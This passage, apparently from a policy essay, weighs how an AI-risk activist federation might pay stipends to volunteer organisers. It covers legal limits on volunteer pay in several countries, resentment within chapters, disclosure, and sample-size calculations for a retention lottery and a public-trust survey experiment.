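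In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act generally exempts people who freely give their time to a non-profit without expecting pay. Calling someone a volunteer isn't enough to exempt them. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a religious foundation had to pay wages to people who worked in its businesses for food, clothing and shelter, even though they insisted they were volunteers.

Federal rules let public bodies pay volunteers such as firefighters a "nominal fee", which the Department of Labor has generally taken to mean no more than 20 percent of what an employee would earn for the same work. If an employed organiser would earn $20 an hour, the limit would be $4 an hour, or about $139 a month for eight hours a week. A campaign group can't be sure that the same rule applies to it.

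| | What a group can most safely pay a volunteer | Minimum wage for adults | Monthly wage for eight hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Up to €220 a month and €2,200 a year towards costs, without receipts | €14.99 an hour | €520 |
| Britain | Actual or reasonably estimated expenses | £12.71 an hour | £441 |
| United States | Actual expenses | $7.25 an hour (higher in many states) | $251 |

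A federation therefore can't safely offer the same stipend everywhere. It might pay a modest allowance in the Netherlands, repay expenses in Britain and employ people part-time wherever it wants to direct their work.

### What should the money buy?

The easiest choice is to pay people to organise rather than to attend. Oliver and Marwell's argument against paying a crowd is untested but strong, and a month of Sanne's stipend would pay only eight people €20 each to attend a single protest.

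Attendance is easier to check than organising, so groups tend to count events. Under its 2024 terms, PauseAI counted protests. A better agreement would exclude time at protests from the eight hours and ask for a short monthly note on whom the organiser had met and trained. The federation could then truthfully say that it pays nobody to protest.

Choosing between ten stipends and one part-time post is harder. Suppose an employed organiser costs €25 an hour, including holiday pay and the employer's contributions. The €21,000 would then pay for 840 hours a year, or about 16 a week. The ten stipends would cover 4,160 hours a year, but most recipients were probably active already. If each had been giving six hours a week unpaid, only 1,040 of those hours would be extra. The stipends add more time than the post if each recipient gives more than about 1.6 hours a week beyond what she would have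 given unpaid.

No study shows how many hours a stipend of this size adds. The Experience Corps comparison can't show this because tutors had to promise a set number of hours to get a stipend.

The extra hours also allow different kinds of work. An employee can meet officials during the working day and spend months training volunteers, while ten part-time organisers can hold meetings in ten towns. If the employee leaves, the federation loses everything it was paying for, much as the Knoxville group no longer knew how to win grants after its organisers had gone. A federation with many volunteers and nobody to train them probably needs the employee, but one with a single promising organiser in each of ten towns has more use for the stipends.

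Stipends could also cause resentment, because most members of a chapter won't receive one. Suppose Sanne's chapter has twelve members, and the stipend lets her work three more hours a week. If the other eleven each do 20 minutes less a week because they feel passed over, the chapter loses 3 hours and 40 minutes, which is more than it gained. A 20-minute drop would be hard to notice in any one member.

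The evidence for resentment comes mostly from cases such as the Mississippi staff of the 1960s, who objected to unequal pay that followed no clear rule. These cases show that resentment can be serious, but not how often it arises. VCA advises organisations to apply the same payment rules to every volunteer or to make the reason for any difference clear. Need is probably easier to accept as a reason than merit, because a member who is turned down for not needing the money hasn't had her work judged inferior. But assessing need means asking people about their rent and savings. PauseAI instead gives priority to people whose work shows "high impact potential".

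### How long, who decides and who knows?

A fixed-term stipend makes the cost predictable and lets a chapter pass the stipend to someone else. A renewable stipend keeps experienced organisers, but a recipient who hopes for renewal has a reason to please whoever grants it. No study compares the two for activists. The experience of the Ugandan health workers suggests that people may leave when they receive less than they expected, which is a reason to state the exact end date.

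The federation could offer the stipend for six months, renewable once, and decide on renewal by the end of the fourth month, so that a recipient who will lose the money has time to find other work. Each six-month stipend costs €1,050, and the federation should have that sum in the bank before anyone signs.

Who chooses the recipients matters more than the size of the stipend suggests. Headquarters can compare applicants from different countries and stop chapter leaders from awarding the stipend to themselves or their friends. But chapter members know who does the work. At PauseAI, global leadership makes the final decision, though chapter leaders are involved in stipends for chapter work.

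If renewing a stipend depends on following headquarters' priorities, organisers may stop voicing disagreement. Suppose 25 chapters each send one delegate to elect the federation's board, and ten of the delegates hold stipends that the board can end. A challenger needs 13 votes, and those ten delegates could each lose €175 a month by backing her. Even if the stipends change no votes, the losing side may suspect that they did.

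The evidence for this danger, such as SANE's charter rule, is historical and indirect, and nobody has measured how €175 a month affects dissent. A sensible compromise is to have chapters nominate candidates and a panel made up mostly of chapter members choose among them. Headquarters could end a stipend early for misconduct or failure to do any work, but not for disagreement about strategy. Giving headquarters less control also makes the arrangement look less like employment.

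Publishing recipients' names would let outsiders check the federation's claims, but it could also expose organisers to abuse and awkward questions from employers. The experiments on hidden sponsors are a reason to disclose the payments, but not necessarily the names. The federation could publish how many people it pays, how much, for what work and with whose money, and name only those who agree. Members of a chapter should know which of their colleagues are paid, since they will find out anyway. An organiser who speaks to reporters as a concerned citizen should mention her stipend without being asked.

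### A lottery to test retention

To learn whether a stipend keeps people active, the federation has to pay some organisers and not others, without basing the choice on their commitment. It could invite applications, reject anyone unsuitable and choose the recipients at random from the rest.

The size of the test depends on the difference it needs to detect. Suppose half of unpaid organisers are still active after six months, and the federation wants to know whether a stipend raises this to 70 percent. The number of people needed in each group is:

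n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is retention without the stipend (0.5) and p₂ is retention with it (0.7). The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when the stipend has no effect. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of this size if it is real. So:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 90

Ninety stipends of €1,050, each covering six months, cost €94,500. The federation could reduce the cost to €69,300 by drawing two unpaid organisers for every paid one. It would then need only 66 stipends, but 198 applicants instead of 180.

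A group may find it harder to recruit enough applicants than to raise the money. When PauseAI first sought funding for stipends in 2024, it had about 2,000 members but only 100 registered volunteers. Several groups would probably have to run the lottery together.

A rise of 20 percentage points is also optimistic. Detecting a rise in retention from 50 to 60 percent would take about 385 people in each group, and the stipends alone would cost more than €400,000. If a test with 90 people per group found no effect, the stipend could still have a smaller but useful one.

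Both groups should receive the same training and the same monthly call, because regular attention might keep people active without money. The federation should reimburse the unpaid group's expenses, so that the test compares a stipend with the arrangement it would replace. It should also define "active" in advance, for example as running or helping to run at least one activity in the sixth month, and ask another member to confirm each person's activity, because the Vermont firefighters overstated their hours when they reported their own.

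Some applicants may quit because they lost the draw, which would make the stipend look more effective than it is. Telling everyone the odds before they apply should soften the disappointment but won't remove it. Losers who work beside a winner may also feel resentful. The federation could avoid that by drawing chapters instead of individuals, but members of a chapter tend to stay or leave together, so each extra member adds less information. With five applicants per chapter and a correlation of 0.05 between applicants in the same chapter, each group would need about 108 people instead of 90.

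The federation might learn the most by checking again at nine and twelve months, after payments have ended, to see whether people who had been paid became less willing to work for free. No study of activists has shown this effect. The lottery could not show whether advertising a stipend attracts less committed people, because everyone in it would have answered the same advertisement.

### A survey experiment to test trust

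Testing what the public thinks is much cheaper. A survey company could show people a short news report about Emma, who hands out leaflets in her town calling for an international treaty on advanced AI. Each person would read one of four versions, chosen at random:

- Emma is a volunteer and receives no money.
- Emma tells people that the group's members fund her stipend of £150 a month.
- A newspaper reveals that Emma receives the same stipend from the same source, which she had not mentioned.
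- Emma tells people that the group's members pay her a salary of £2,500 a month.

Everyone would then rate from 0 to 10 how much they trust Emma and her group, and say whether they believe her about AI and would sign her petition. Comparing the volunteer Emma with the openly paid Emma would show the effect of a disclosed stipend. Comparing the two paid Emmas would show the effect of being found out. The second comparison is imperfect, because readers may assume that a newspaper would report a stipend only if something was wrong with it.

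For a difference between two averages, the number needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, measured in standard deviations. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a d of 0.2 is half a point on the trust scale. Then:

n = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 390

Four versions need about 1,560 people. At an assumed €3 per completed survey, that costs about €4,700, a twentieth of the price of the retention lottery.

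The federation would want to compare several pairs of versions, and each comparison adds another chance of a false positive. If it chose three comparisons in advance and applied a stricter standard to each, it would need about 525 people per group. A fifth version that didn't mention money would also be valuable, because people who meet an activist in the street usually hear nothing about her pay, and telling them that she is unpaid may raise their trust above its normal level. Chow and Levin's experiment had a similar weakness.

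A survey can't reproduce weeks of hostile coverage, and people may forgive a fictional Emma more readily than a neighbour who had misled them. But it would provide the missing test of the effect of pay alone, and an AI risk group could afford to run it before paying anyone.

### What ten stipends can still teach

A lottery with ten paid and ten unpaid organisers would have only about a 15 percent chance of detecting a rise in retention from 50 to 70 percent. If seven of the ten recipients were still active after six months, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 89 percent. So the federation shouldn't tell donors that the stipends worked based on that result, or conclude that they failed if only four recipients stayed.

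Ten stipends are enough to reveal common problems. If 30 percent of recipients would run into trouble with tax or benefits, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of the ten will. For a problem that affects 5 percent, the chance is only 40 percent, so a smooth first year is weak evidence against rare disasters.

The federation could also find out what the money replaces. Recipients could record their travel costs and paid work for a month before the stipend starts and again in its fourth month. If Sanne gives up a Saturday shift, the stipend has freed some of her time, but if her hours stay the same and she spends the money on train fares, reimbursing her expenses would have worked as well. The federation could also give the rest of her chapter anonymous questionnaires before and after, asking whether they do more or less than they used to and whether they think the choice of recipient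 was fair.

Several small rounds of stipends can be combined into the larger test. A budget of €21,000 covers twenty six-month stipends a year, ten at a time, so one federation would need four and a half years to pay 90 people. Five groups with the same budget could pay that many within a year if they chose recipients by lottery, used the same definition of "active" and shared their results.
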